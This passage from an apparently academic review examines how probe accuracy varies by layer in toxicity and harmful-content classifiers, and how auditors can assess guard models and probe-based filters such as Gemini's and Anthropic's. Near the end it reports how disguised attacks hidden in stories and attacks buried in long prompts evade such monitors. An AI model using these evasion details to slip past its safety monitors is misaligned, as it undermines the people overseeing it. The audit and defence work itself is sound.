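| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | layer 9, head 5 | 5.0 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | layer 6, head 1 | 11.6 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | layer 11, head 2 | 0.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | layer 4, head 1 | 0.5 points |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the Jigsaw classifiers rely on a single dominant head, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many. They suggest that toxicity in Jigsaw is easier to predict from the words, whereas ToxiGen requires more nuanced processing.

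The contrast between the datasets is large, but "single dominant head" overstates it. Chance is 50%, so by Jiang's formula the relative drop on Jigsaw is 0.18 for BERT and 0.39 for RoBERTa. Without the head, both classifiers keep more than half of their advantage over chance. The small losses on ToxiGen may also understate the importance of individual heads, because another head can supply the same information, as the second coordinate did in the example with two copies of *y*. Deleting heads in groups would test this. Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers an input unlike any in training, which may account for some of the drop.

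They extended the analysis to Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 1,024 attention heads, and found that particular heads in all of these classifiers contribute to errors on texts with altered wording.

The head that mattered most was in the middle of RoBERTa and in the last third of BERT. If the classifiers do recognise Jigsaw's toxic comments mainly by their words, this is another reason not to equate wording with early layers. But the ablation does not show what information a head carries. Removing a head that passes on the presence of an insult could reduce accuracy as much as removing one that passes on a judgment about the whole sentence. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to repeat the ablation on posts whose wording and meaning conflict and see which decisions change.

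## Can depth profiles be compared between architectures?

An auditor choosing between two filters can justify preferring the one whose probing curve rises later only if a given depth means the same thing in both networks, which is Premise 4. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's ablations give a reason to doubt this, because the head that mattered most to the Jigsaw classifier was at layer 9 in BERT and layer 6 in RoBERTa, although both networks have 12 layers. Published profiles for harmful content differ much more, with peaks anywhere from mid-depth to the last layer. Differences in method could explain much of this variation, but some remains even when one team uses the same method on every network.

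### Putting two networks on one axis

Suppose the auditor wants to compare layer 6 of a 12-layer encoder with layer 16 of a 32-layer decoder. Both models are transformers, but attention runs in both directions in an encoder, such as BERT-base, and only backwards in a decoder, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Layers are usually aligned by relative depth, which is 0.5 for both of these. Whether they are comparable depends on several further choices.

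The first is where the count starts. If the software numbers the output of the first processing layer 0, the output of "layer 6" has passed through seven layers and that of "layer 16" through seventeen. The true relative depths are then 0.58 and 0.53, so the off-by-one error shifts the encoder's relative depth by 8 percentage points and the decoder's by 3.

This problem probably affects a published result. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report that information about self-harm "crystallizes" at 93% to 97% of network depth. In their table, the best layer is the last one in six of eight cases and the next to last in the other two, which is 100% or 96% of depth. The published percentages fit if they numbered the layers from 0 but divided by the total number of layers. The last layer would then be at 15/16 = 94% in the shortest network and 33/34 = 97% in the longest, and the next-to-last layer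 of a 28-layer network would be at 26/28 = 93%. Most of the spread between 93% and 97% would then come from differences in network length.

Relative depth also ignores how much computation the network has done. Halfway through, the encoder has run 6 attention steps and the decoder has run 16. If a property takes four steps to compute in any network, it becomes readable at a relative depth of 0.33 in the encoder and 0.13 in the decoder. But if longer networks spread the same work over more layers, relative depth is the better scale. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes reached 90% accuracy on the same questions at layer 2 in Qwen and layer 11 in Gemma.

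The direction of attention determines what each token's vector can contain. In the post "You people are animals, said the man I reported," the encoder's hidden state for "animals" can reflect that the writer is quoting someone else. The decoder's hidden state for "animals" can't reflect this at any depth, because "said" comes later. If the auditor averages the vectors for all nine words, every vector in the encoder can carry information about "reported", but only the last one in the decoder can.

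Using a single token doesn't solve this, because the best token differs between architectures. BERT's marker token stands at the start of the text and gathers information from all of it. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so at each layer a start marker has the same hidden state for every text, and a probe on it could do no better than chance. The last token is therefore the natural choice in a decoder. When a researcher wraps the text in a chat format, the last token is typically the same marker for every text. Its embedding contains nothing about the text, so the curve must start at chance, whereas a mean-pooled curve can start high if single words predict the label.

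Probes on wider networks also have more capacity. BERT-base has hidden states of 768 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a logistic regression fits 769 numbers for BERT and 4,097 for Llama, including the constant. A linear classifier can fit any labelling of a training set that has no more examples than the classifier has fitted numbers, unless the examples lie in a special arrangement. With twice as many examples it can fit half of all labellings, and beyond that the share soon falls to almost zero. With 2,000 training posts, a probe on Llama could therefore fit random labels without error, while a probe on BERT could almost never do so. The extra capacity may raise Llama's curve by picking up weak signals or lower it through overfitting. An auditor can reduce both networks' vectors to the same number of dimensions before probing, though this may discard a direction that matters but varies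 little.

The last difference is in the size of the vectors. BERT normalises its vectors at the end of every layer, so they stay about the same size. Llama adds each step's output to a running total, which tends to grow with depth, and normalises the total only after the last layer. As Jiang noted for the GPT-NeoX family, the final point on the curve may therefore come from a normalised vector, unlike the earlier points. Rescaling every dimension at every layer, using averages from the training data, removes most of this difference.

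A more robust comparison could use reference properties. Suppose probes can read negated sentiment at layer 4 of the encoder and layer 12 of the decoder, and toxicity at layers 6 and 14. We can learn little from the relative depths for toxicity, which are 0.50 and 0.44. But in both networks toxicity becomes readable after negated sentiment, and this order doesn't depend on how we count layers. It could still depend on the type of probe, as Li and colleagues showed for grammatical tasks.

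### Where harmful content peaks

Two published profiles come from the same model, Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Jiao and colleagues trained probes on harmful prompts and replies from seven benchmarks, and the middle layers had the best F1, about 79. Jiao and Anderson probed recordings of AI agents, and macro-F1 rose to 80.9 at layer 22 before falling to 79.0 at the last layer. The similarity between the profiles is encouraging, but the studies are not independent because Jiao and Anderson worked on both.

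In the widest survey, *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) probed nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts from seven safety benchmarks. They used the last token of each prompt and picked each model's best layer on a held-out part of the training data. The average AUROC was 0.941 at the best layer and 0.933 at the last layer.

The probe in Meyoyan and Del Corro's *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reads all layers of Llama 3.2 3B at once and learns how much weight to give each one. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to chatbots, it gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts. For harmless prompts, it put most of the weight on layers 27 and 28 and a smaller share on layer 0.

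*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) concerns models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Probes that predicted a model's own harmful behaviour had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95 and scored highest at layers 32 to 48. Probes for how the same models assess themselves scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, with little variation between layers.

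Another set of profiles comes from the self-published *LLM Guardrails Probing*. It trained probes on Aegis 2.0, a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA, and chose the best layer by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC puts more emphasis on the unsafe class than AUROC does.

| Study | Network (layers) | Data | Measure | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (36) | harmful prompts and replies | F1, mean pooling | middle layers |
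| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B (36) | agent recordings | macro-F1 | layer 22 (61%) |
| Sim and Park | nine models | harmful prompts | AUROC, last token | varies; best layer 0.008 above the last |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | ToxicChat | learned layer weights | layers 17–28 for toxic prompts |
| *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* | fine-tuned models | models' own harmful behaviour | AUROC | layers 32–48 |
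| *LLM Guardrails Probing* | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Aegis 2.0 | PR-AUC | layer 14 (54%) |
| | Gemma 3 4B (34), two entries | Aegis 2.0 | PR-AUC | layers 16 and 34 (47% and 100%) |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base (36), two entries | Aegis 2.0 | PR-AUC | layers 26 and 36 (72% and 100%) |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | four models (16 to 34) | self-harm posts, two datasets | AUROC, last token | last layer or the one before |

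The errors of the self-harm probes suggest that a peak at the last layer does not mean models process self-harm more deeply than other harmful content. Even at the best layer, false positives on X-Sensitive were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts that begin with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis, all of which use the vocabulary of self-harm without expressing the writer's own distress. The posts that the probes missed were mostly figurative, or mentioned self-harm in connection with the law, the news or pop culture. A probe that peaks at the last layer may therefore still rely heavily on wording.

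### How much of the disagreement comes from method?

Peak layers are unstable when a curve is nearly flat. The two entries for Qwen3-4B-Base in *LLM Guardrails Probing* come from the same network and dataset, yet their best layers are ten apart, with similar cross-validated PR-AUC scores of 0.945 and 0.938. In the agent study, the score dropped 1.9 points from the peak to the last layer, and the margin of error on the probe's mean test score was also ±1.9 points. Comparing two layers on the same items is more precise than that margin suggests, but a 1.9-point drop is still weak evidence that harm is located at layer 22.

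The documentation lists the same pre-trained model for both Gemma 3 4B entries, although one appears to be the instruction-tuned model, with a peak at layer 16, and the other its base model, with a peak at layer 34. Instruction tuning may have moved the peak by 18 layers, or the difference may be another case of instability.

These entries suggest that depth affects how well a probe transfers from English to Russian. All the probes were trained on English texts and scored about equally well on English test texts, but their scores on Russian texts differed widely. The entries are not enough to locate the peak.

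| Network | Layer | PR-AUC, English | PR-AUC, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 of 26 | 0.932 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 4B, listed as instruction-tuned | 16 of 34 | 0.928 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26 of 36 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36 of 36 | 0.920 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 4B, listed as base | 34 of 34 | 0.935 | 0.715 |

The three probes on intermediate layers did much better in Russian than the two on last layers. This may be because the last layers of a language model prepare the next word, which depends on the language, while intermediate layers represent content in a way that is more similar across languages. Five probes are not enough to establish this. Still, a profile on unfamiliar data can show a difference between layers that does not appear in a profile on familiar data.

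Differences in the scale of hidden states between layers could contribute to the late peaks for self-harm. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not normalise the hidden states, and they applied the same penalty on large weights at every layer. If the values at a late layer are eight times as large as those at an early one, roughly the growth Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-2 1B, the probe can draw the same boundary with weights one eighth as large. The penalty depends on the squared weights, so it is 64 times smaller. It therefore restricts probes on late layers less, which lets them make more use of weak signals, and accuracy may rise with depth for this reason alone. The dataset is also small. Each test fold of X-Sensitive has 80 posts, and the AUROC of the best probe on Gemma-3-4B had a standard deviation of 0.05 across folds.

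Within one network, the peak layer can depend on the type of readout. Besides the probes, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros computed a self-harm direction at each layer by subtracting the average hidden state of control posts from that of self-harm posts. They projected every post onto this direction and measured *d*, the gap between the two classes' average projections divided by the typical spread within a class.

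On the second self-harm dataset, *d* in Llama 3.2 3B reached its highest value, 2.20, at layer 14, halfway through the network. The probes' AUROC kept rising until layer 27, where *d* was 2.08. The reported peak for the same posts and network could therefore be in the middle or late, depending on the measure used.

The readout also changes how networks compare. Tsatsos uses the formula Φ(*d* / √2), which estimates the AUROC that a single direction would give. The next table compares this estimate with the published AUROC of the full probe.

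| Network | Probe, X-Sensitive | One direction, X-Sensitive | Probe, second dataset | One direction, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Gemma ranks best of the four models on X-Sensitive when measured with a probe, but worst on both datasets when measured with a single direction. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma spreads the information over many dimensions, which a probe can combine but a single direction can't. The single-direction estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the study seems to have used the same posts to find the direction and to measure *d*. This may be why Qwen's estimate exceeds its probe score.

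Class averages hold up better on new data than logistic regression does. Sim and Park measured how far apart different readouts kept safe and unsafe prompts in the last third of each network. On the training benchmarks, logistic regression separated the two groups about 2.6 times as strongly as class averages did. On a benchmark left out of training, it retained only 43% of that separation on average, while class averages separated the prompts slightly better than they had on the training benchmarks. The late part of a profile may therefore look high or low depending on whether the probe was optimised and whether the benchmark was used in training.

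The layer weights that Meyoyan and Del Corro report are not accuracies, so their peak is hard to place beside the others. Their simpler probe first condenses each layer into one vector **v**(*l*), then computes

*s*(*l*) = tanh(**w** · **v**(*l*))

weight(*l*) = exp(*s*(*l*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*j*))

The sum runs over all 29 layers, including layer 0. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no layer can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. A single layer's weight can be at most about 0.21, compared with 0.034 if all layers count equally. The formula would therefore spread the weight over many layers even if one layer held all the safety information. Meyoyan and Del Corro infer from the lack of a dominant layer that this information is distributed over many layers, which may be true, but the weights don't establish it.

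The weights also vary by prompt and seem to follow the probe's answer. When the probe mistook a toxic prompt for a harmless one, the weights resembled those of harmless prompts, and vice versa. So the share of weight on layer 0 doesn't show that harmless prompts are recognisable from their wording.

Finally, "harmful" may refer to different properties. Jiao and Anderson estimated one direction for harmful content, such as instructions for turning a drone into a weapon, and another for unsafe tool use, such as passing a password to a tool with an unclear description. The directions were almost at right angles through most layers of two language models. When they removed what the two kinds of risk had in common and trained a readout for each, the readouts had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of risk but only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. A curve for one kind of harm therefore does not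 describe harm in general, and self-harm posts, jailbreaks and insults may well differ in the same way.

### Several networks under one protocol

Comparisons by a single team avoid most of these problems. Sim and Park used the same prompts, token position and rescaling for all nine models. The table shows their published AUROC scores, averaged over the three models in each family. The hard prompts come from three benchmarks based on real users' messages, human labels or preference judgments.

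| Family | Last layer, all prompts | Best layer, all prompts | Last layer, hard prompts | Best layer, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.856 | 0.881 |
| Qwen3 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.844 | 0.853 |

In the Gemma models, the best layer outperforms the last one by 0.015 on all prompts and 0.025 on hard ones. In the Llama models, the choice of layer makes almost no difference, and the last layer is slightly better on hard prompts. Llama outperforms Gemma when both are compared at the last layer, but does worse when both are compared at the best layer. The gap between Gemma's best and last layers is about the same size at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

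An auditor who compared filters only at their last layers would thus underrate those built on Gemma 2. But the table doesn't show what causes the difference, because the families differ in training data as well as design. Gemma 3 may behave differently from Gemma 2, since Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found its best layer at the very end.

Training data alone can change the layer at which a profile peaks. De Vries and colleagues found that the layer weights peaked earlier in the multilingual BERT than in the Dutch one. Both models have 12 layers of essentially the same design, so expressing the peaks as relative depth doesn't remove the difference. If the same happens with toxicity, two moderation filters with identical architectures could have different profiles only because one was trained on more languages.

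Architecture can also affect depth profiles, at least on simple tasks. On Jiang's bracket task, probe accuracy reached its ceiling after one transformer layer but rose gradually in Mamba. One attention step can use all earlier brackets at once, while a Mamba layer carries a running summary forward, so one layer involves a different kind of computation in each. An early plateau in a transformer and a slow rise in Mamba would therefore not be evidence that either network had the more superficial solution.

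Meyoyan and Del Corro compared a conventional model, Llama 3.2 3B, with two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. The same three types of probe ranked in the same order on all three models. The most elaborate type, which uses a small attention mechanism of its own, had an F1 of 84.5 on Llama and 86.2 and 83.8 on the others. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as evidence that the spread of safety information across layers is not unique to Llama. The scores show that probes work on all three models, but not that the information is at the same depth in each, because each probe combines all layers.

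### Guard models and the models they come from

Layer numbers are easiest to compare between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, because the architecture stays the same. This comparison is also the most directly relevant to content classifiers, since developers usually make guard models by fine-tuning a general language model.

Jiao and Anderson probed three guards and the models they came from, using the paired recordings in which only a tool's description differs. The guards were Qwen3Guard-4B and AgentDoG-4B, both based on Qwen3-4B, and LlamaGuard3-8B, based on Llama 3.1 8B. The internal direction ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in the original models. In both groups it worked best in intermediate layers and less well towards the end. Evidently, safety training did not create this information or make the guards use it in their outputs, which did no better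 than chance.

A control makes it less likely that the direction simply detects a vague description. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction in Qwen3-4B scored the edited version higher in only 54% of pairs. The direction therefore depends on which tool the agent uses, not just on the wording of the descriptions.

The guards did much better on harmful content, where their output scores ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly. A guard's output score depends on one fixed direction in the last layer, as does a language model's choice between "Yes" and "No". Consistent with the guards' better results on harmful content, this direction was clearly aligned with the direction for harmful content in all three guards, but hardly more aligned with the direction for unsafe tool use than a random direction would be. Jiao and Anderson treat this as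 a description, not as proof of cause.

To see what fine-tuning adds, they also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same recordings as the probes. "All layers" in the table is a readout that combines selected dimensions from every layer. The figures are mean macro-F1 on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer of the original model | 80.7 | 81.6 |
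| All layers of the original model | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Output of the fine-tuned model | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| All layers of the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 |

Fine-tuning improved the all-layer readout by only 0.3 points in Qwen and 1.6 in Llama. Most of the usable information was already in the base model, and fine-tuning mainly trained the model to use it in its answer. A guard's depth profile may therefore look much like its base model's and provide little information about its guard training. However, these scores combine all layers, so fine-tuning could still have moved information between layers.

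In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, each probe for harmful behaviour trained on one fine-tuned model scored above chance on all the others, across 30 combinations, with the best results again at layers 32 to 48. Comparing the same layer is reasonable when models are this similar. A probe trained on BERT-base can't be applied to Llama 3.1 8B, because it takes 768 numbers as input and Llama's hidden state has 4,096.

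### Layers with little left to do

Relative depth counts every layer equally, but some layers may contribute very little. In convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, this leads to a "tail pattern", in which probe accuracy rises to a plateau well before the final layer and stays there. The plateau reflects the fit between the network and its input more than how abstract the classes are.

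Image size can change a depth profile even when the architecture and classes stay the same. With 3 × 3 filters and no reduction in resolution, each layer lets a position draw on one more pixel in every direction. After 16 layers, a position in the centre can draw on the whole of an image 32 pixels wide. Further layers can refine the result but can't add any new part of the image. For an image 64 pixels wide, reaching this point takes 32 layers. If probe accuracy levelled off once the central position could draw on the whole image, the plateau in a 40-layer network would start at a relative depth of 0.4 for the smaller images and 0.8 for the larger ones.

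Alain and Bengio's network with a bypassed first half is a more extreme case, since its first 64 layers did nothing useful. Plotting its curve by relative depth would make the classes appear to emerge late, although the working part of the network only began processing the input at the midpoint.

Transformers don't have this limit on how much context each layer can use, but many of their layers may still be unnecessary for a classification task. When Jiao and Anderson restricted their all-layer readout on Qwen3-4B to the first 22 of 36 layers, macro-F1 fell only from 86.2 to 85.3. The last 14 layers may matter a great deal for generating text, the model's original training task. A guard built without them would perform almost identically, but the peak at layer 22 would move from a relative depth of 0.61 to 1.

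### An audit of two closely related networks

Even a shared design doesn't ensure that findings transfer. A forum post from 2026 describes an audit of two classifiers that label short recordings as genuine or fake human speech. They share the design of their final stages and learned from the same labelled recordings, but differ mainly in their front ends. One starts with 70 fixed sound filters and has about 298,000 parameters, while the other starts with a large pre-trained speech model and has about 318 million. The larger network's training also included artificially distorted recordings, so the front end isn't the only possible cause of any difference between the two networks.

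Of nine interpretability findings tested on both networks, three transferred cleanly, three reversed, one held only under certain conditions, and two had no meaning in the second network. For example, asking which frequencies reveal a fake makes sense for the first network, whose 23 internal positions correspond to frequency bands, but not for the second, which has 42 abstract dimensions instead.

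A separate experiment compared one internal monitor for deliberate attacks from each network, and which monitor did better depended on the comparison set. The first network's monitor was better at telling attacked recordings from untouched ones, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.823. But a useful monitor also has to ignore harmless changes such as compression. When the comparison set consisted of harmlessly altered recordings, the second network's monitor did better, with 0.920 against 0.851.

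The post is a single author's project without peer review, and the author calls the result a demonstration, not an estimate of how often findings transfer. But the two networks should have been a favourable case, because it is clear which of their final stages correspond. At one of these shared stages, the author took the hidden state of a genuine recording and added the difference between the average fake and the average genuine recording. In the first network, the probability of "genuine" fell from 0.997 to 0.015. At the same stage of the second network, no tested amount changed the answer, in either direction. The probes in this experiment were all between 98.8% and 99.8% accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference between the networks.

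## Can a depth profile audit a deployed content classifier?

An auditor can plot a depth profile only with access to a filter's hidden states, which rules out many deployed filters. Even with access, other steps in the audit matter more to the verdict than the profile does.

### Which filters an auditor can open

Several companies publish the weights of their guard models, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models and record their hidden states, as Jiao and Anderson did with Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. But the published model may differ from the filter a platform runs, because the platform can fine-tune its own copy.

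Other filters are available only through an interface that takes in a text and returns a score. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight hate-speech detectors and lists two as closed: OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, new usage requests for Perspective end in February 2026 and the service ends on 31 December 2026. After that, outsiders won't be able to run even a simple behavioural test on it.

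An auditor could train an open model to imitate a closed filter's outputs and then probe that model. The resulting profile would describe the open model and might not apply to the filter, because two networks can classify almost every post the same way while using different information.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some auditors stronger rights. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The article doesn't mention model weights or hidden states, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they count as relevant data.

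A provider that wants to keep its weights secret could run the auditor's posts itself and hand over the hidden states. The auditor would then need evidence that those states came from the deployed classifier. If the provider also discloses the output head, the auditor can apply it to the final layer's hidden states and compare the results with the scores from the public interface.

### Filters that are themselves probes

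Developers use probes as filters mainly because they need little computation. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that screened prompts and replies, and they increased computation by 23%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. For a network with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

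In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested two ways to reuse the protected model's own computation. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. One method was a linear probe that scores each token and keeps a moving average:

average at token *t* = 0.5 · score of token *t* + 0.5 · average at token *t* − 1

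The prompt's score is the highest value that this average reaches. The other method copied the model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, and the retrained layer performed about as well as one 25% its size. Cunningham and colleagues did not test either method against attackers trying to defeat it.

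A depth profile helped with the design. In early experiments, probes performed well up to the last layer, which suggested that retraining only the last few layers might be enough. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. A developer can therefore use a flat profile to decide where to attach a classifier, even if it provides little evidence of what the classifier responds to.

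By 2026, other probes were in service besides the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues worked on. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe probes that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to detect cyber misuse while the model responds. OpenAI uses "activation classifiers" for sensitive topics on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and these can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

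A probe can also read a model that doesn't write the replies. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that removes personal data from messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Its probes read one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. They reached an F1 of 96%, against 51% when the same Llama model was asked directly to find the personal data. A smaller model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task did as well as the probes or better, depending on how strictly Goodfire counted matches. Llama 3.1 8B's weights are public, so an outsider could plot a depth profile for it, but they wouldn't have the deployed probe.

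### Why auditing a probe is different

When the filter is itself a probe, Premise 3 (that the classifier uses what the probe reads) holds by construction. The auditor then has to find out what the deployed probe responds to, and a newly trained probe is a poor substitute for it. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Performance could vary substantially between starting points, so an auditor's own probe might have different faults from the deployed one.

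If the deployed classifier is a probe that reads a single layer, only one point in the depth profile describes it. The other points show how probes on other layers would perform, which is useful to the developer.

An auditor who has the weights of a deployed linear probe can do something more direct. In a standard transformer, each layer adds to the hidden state, so the score of a probe at layer *L* splits into one part per layer. If **u**(*k*) is what layer *k* adds, then

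score = **w** · **h**(*L*) + *b* = **w** · **h**(0) + **w** · **u**(1) + … + **w** · **u**(*L*) + *b*

The first term comes straight from the embeddings, before any words have been combined. Two questions with invented scores show how the terms can differ.

| Question | From the embeddings | From layers 1 to *L* | Constant *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +3.1 |
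| How do I kill a Python process? | +2.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The word "kill" pushes both scores up, and the later layers correct the second one. If those layers had added only −0.3 to the second score, the filter would have flagged a harmless question because of its wording. A large contribution from later layers does not prove that the filter responded to meaning, because the feed-forward steps can also react to a single word. A score can also be split into a sum of layer contributions only if the probe is linear. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, so its score cannot be split this way.

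Two classifiers for different harms, each made by retraining only the last layer of the same model, would share every earlier layer, so their profiles on the same input would be identical until the last layer. This design, which Anthropic has tested, is close to the earlier example of a keyword classifier and a meaning classifier with the same hidden layers.

### A probe in a chain of filters

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since probes on fewer layers consistently performed worse in Anthropic's tests. It monitors every exchange, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the second classifier. The final score is

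final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe forwarded.

In this arrangement, the second classifier can correct the probe's false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose the probe scores a harmless chemistry question +2 because of its vocabulary, and the second classifier scores it −3. The final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the question gets through. But if a harmful request in harmless wording scores below the probe's threshold, the second classifier never runs on it. An audit of such a system should therefore focus mainly on harmful content in harmless wording.

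Anthropic found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is consistent with the probe relying partly on technical vocabulary, but isn't enough to show that it does.

These filters also change over time, so an audit describes one version of a filter and needs a date. Anthropic, for example, expanded its probes after analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

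### What behavioural tests show about the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues published error rates from what is almost a cue-conflict test. One test set contains harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Another contains attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid inside stories, with an automated check that the model's reply was still harmful. The figures are in per cent.

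| Filter | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 11.4 | 13.7 | 47.6 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 16.8 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Selected probe | 6.7 | 8.6 | 42.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 14.1 | 8.6 | 20.7 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

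The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash miss the same share of plain attacks, but disguising the attacks raises the probe's error rate to 42.5% and Flash's to 20.7%. The probe therefore seems to depend more than Flash on the wording of plain attacks. It does better than Flash on the harmless security questions, perhaps because its training data included similar ones. The percentages suggest a test set of 149 questions, in which case the probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21.

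Some of the probes' errors reflect the developer's priorities. Kramár and colleagues were willing to flag some harmless security questions that resemble attacks, so they set each probe's threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as false alarms on those questions. An auditor who finds false alarms on such questions should check whether a different threshold would remove them before concluding that the probe can't tell the questions from attacks.

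The first two rows show a failure that no depth profile would reveal. Both probes read the same middle layer and were trained the same way. They differ in how they combine token scores and in the resulting threshold. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. If an attack takes up 100 of them and each scores +10, while every other token scores −1, the average score is still about −1, but the highest moving average is close to +10. However, taking the highest moving average also picks up more chance peaks in harmless text, which probably explains that method's 13.6% false-alarm rate on long prompts.

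### An audit in five steps

An audit of a separate guard model can combine the methods from earlier sections in an order that puts cheap and decisive tests first:

1. Test the filter's decisions on ordinary posts and cue-conflict posts. This requires only its outputs.
2. Train a lexical baseline on the posts that the probes will use. This requires no access to the filter.
3. Plot a depth profile with controls. This requires hidden states.
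4. Change the hidden states and see whether the decisions change. This requires control over the running model.
5. Repeat the steps on a filter with a different architecture.

Suppose a platform uses a toxicity filter built on a 12-layer encoder and gives an auditor the filter's weights. All results in this example are invented. The auditor first collects 200 posts of each of four kinds and records how many of each kind the filter flags. The last two columns belong to step 4.

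| Posts | Flagged | Flagged after erasing wording | Flagged after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 96% | 70% | 95% |
| Harmful, mild wording | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Harmless, mild wording | 3% | 4% | 3% |

On the first and last rows, where wording and meaning agree, the filter is 96.5% accurate. On the two middle rows, it is 51.5% accurate. The auditor can separate the two influences by changing one and holding the other fixed:

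effect of meaning = ((96 − 42) + (45 − 3)) / 2 = 48 points

effect of wording = ((96 − 45) + (42 − 3)) / 2 = 45 points

The filter responds about equally to both. The 3-point difference between the effects is within the sampling error of about 5 points. This result is enough to show that the filter has a serious fault, without any probing of its hidden states.

For the second step, the auditor collects 2,000 new posts, 500 of each kind, and trains a word-count classifier to predict harm. If the posts were perfectly balanced, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. It scores 57%, so some words still distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones in ways the auditor didn't intend, and the probes have to beat 57%.

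In the third step, the auditor trains two probes at each layer on the same posts, one for harm and one for alarming wording.

| Layer | Probe for harm | Probe for alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 96% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |
| 8 | 84% | 93% |
| 12 | 81% | 90% |

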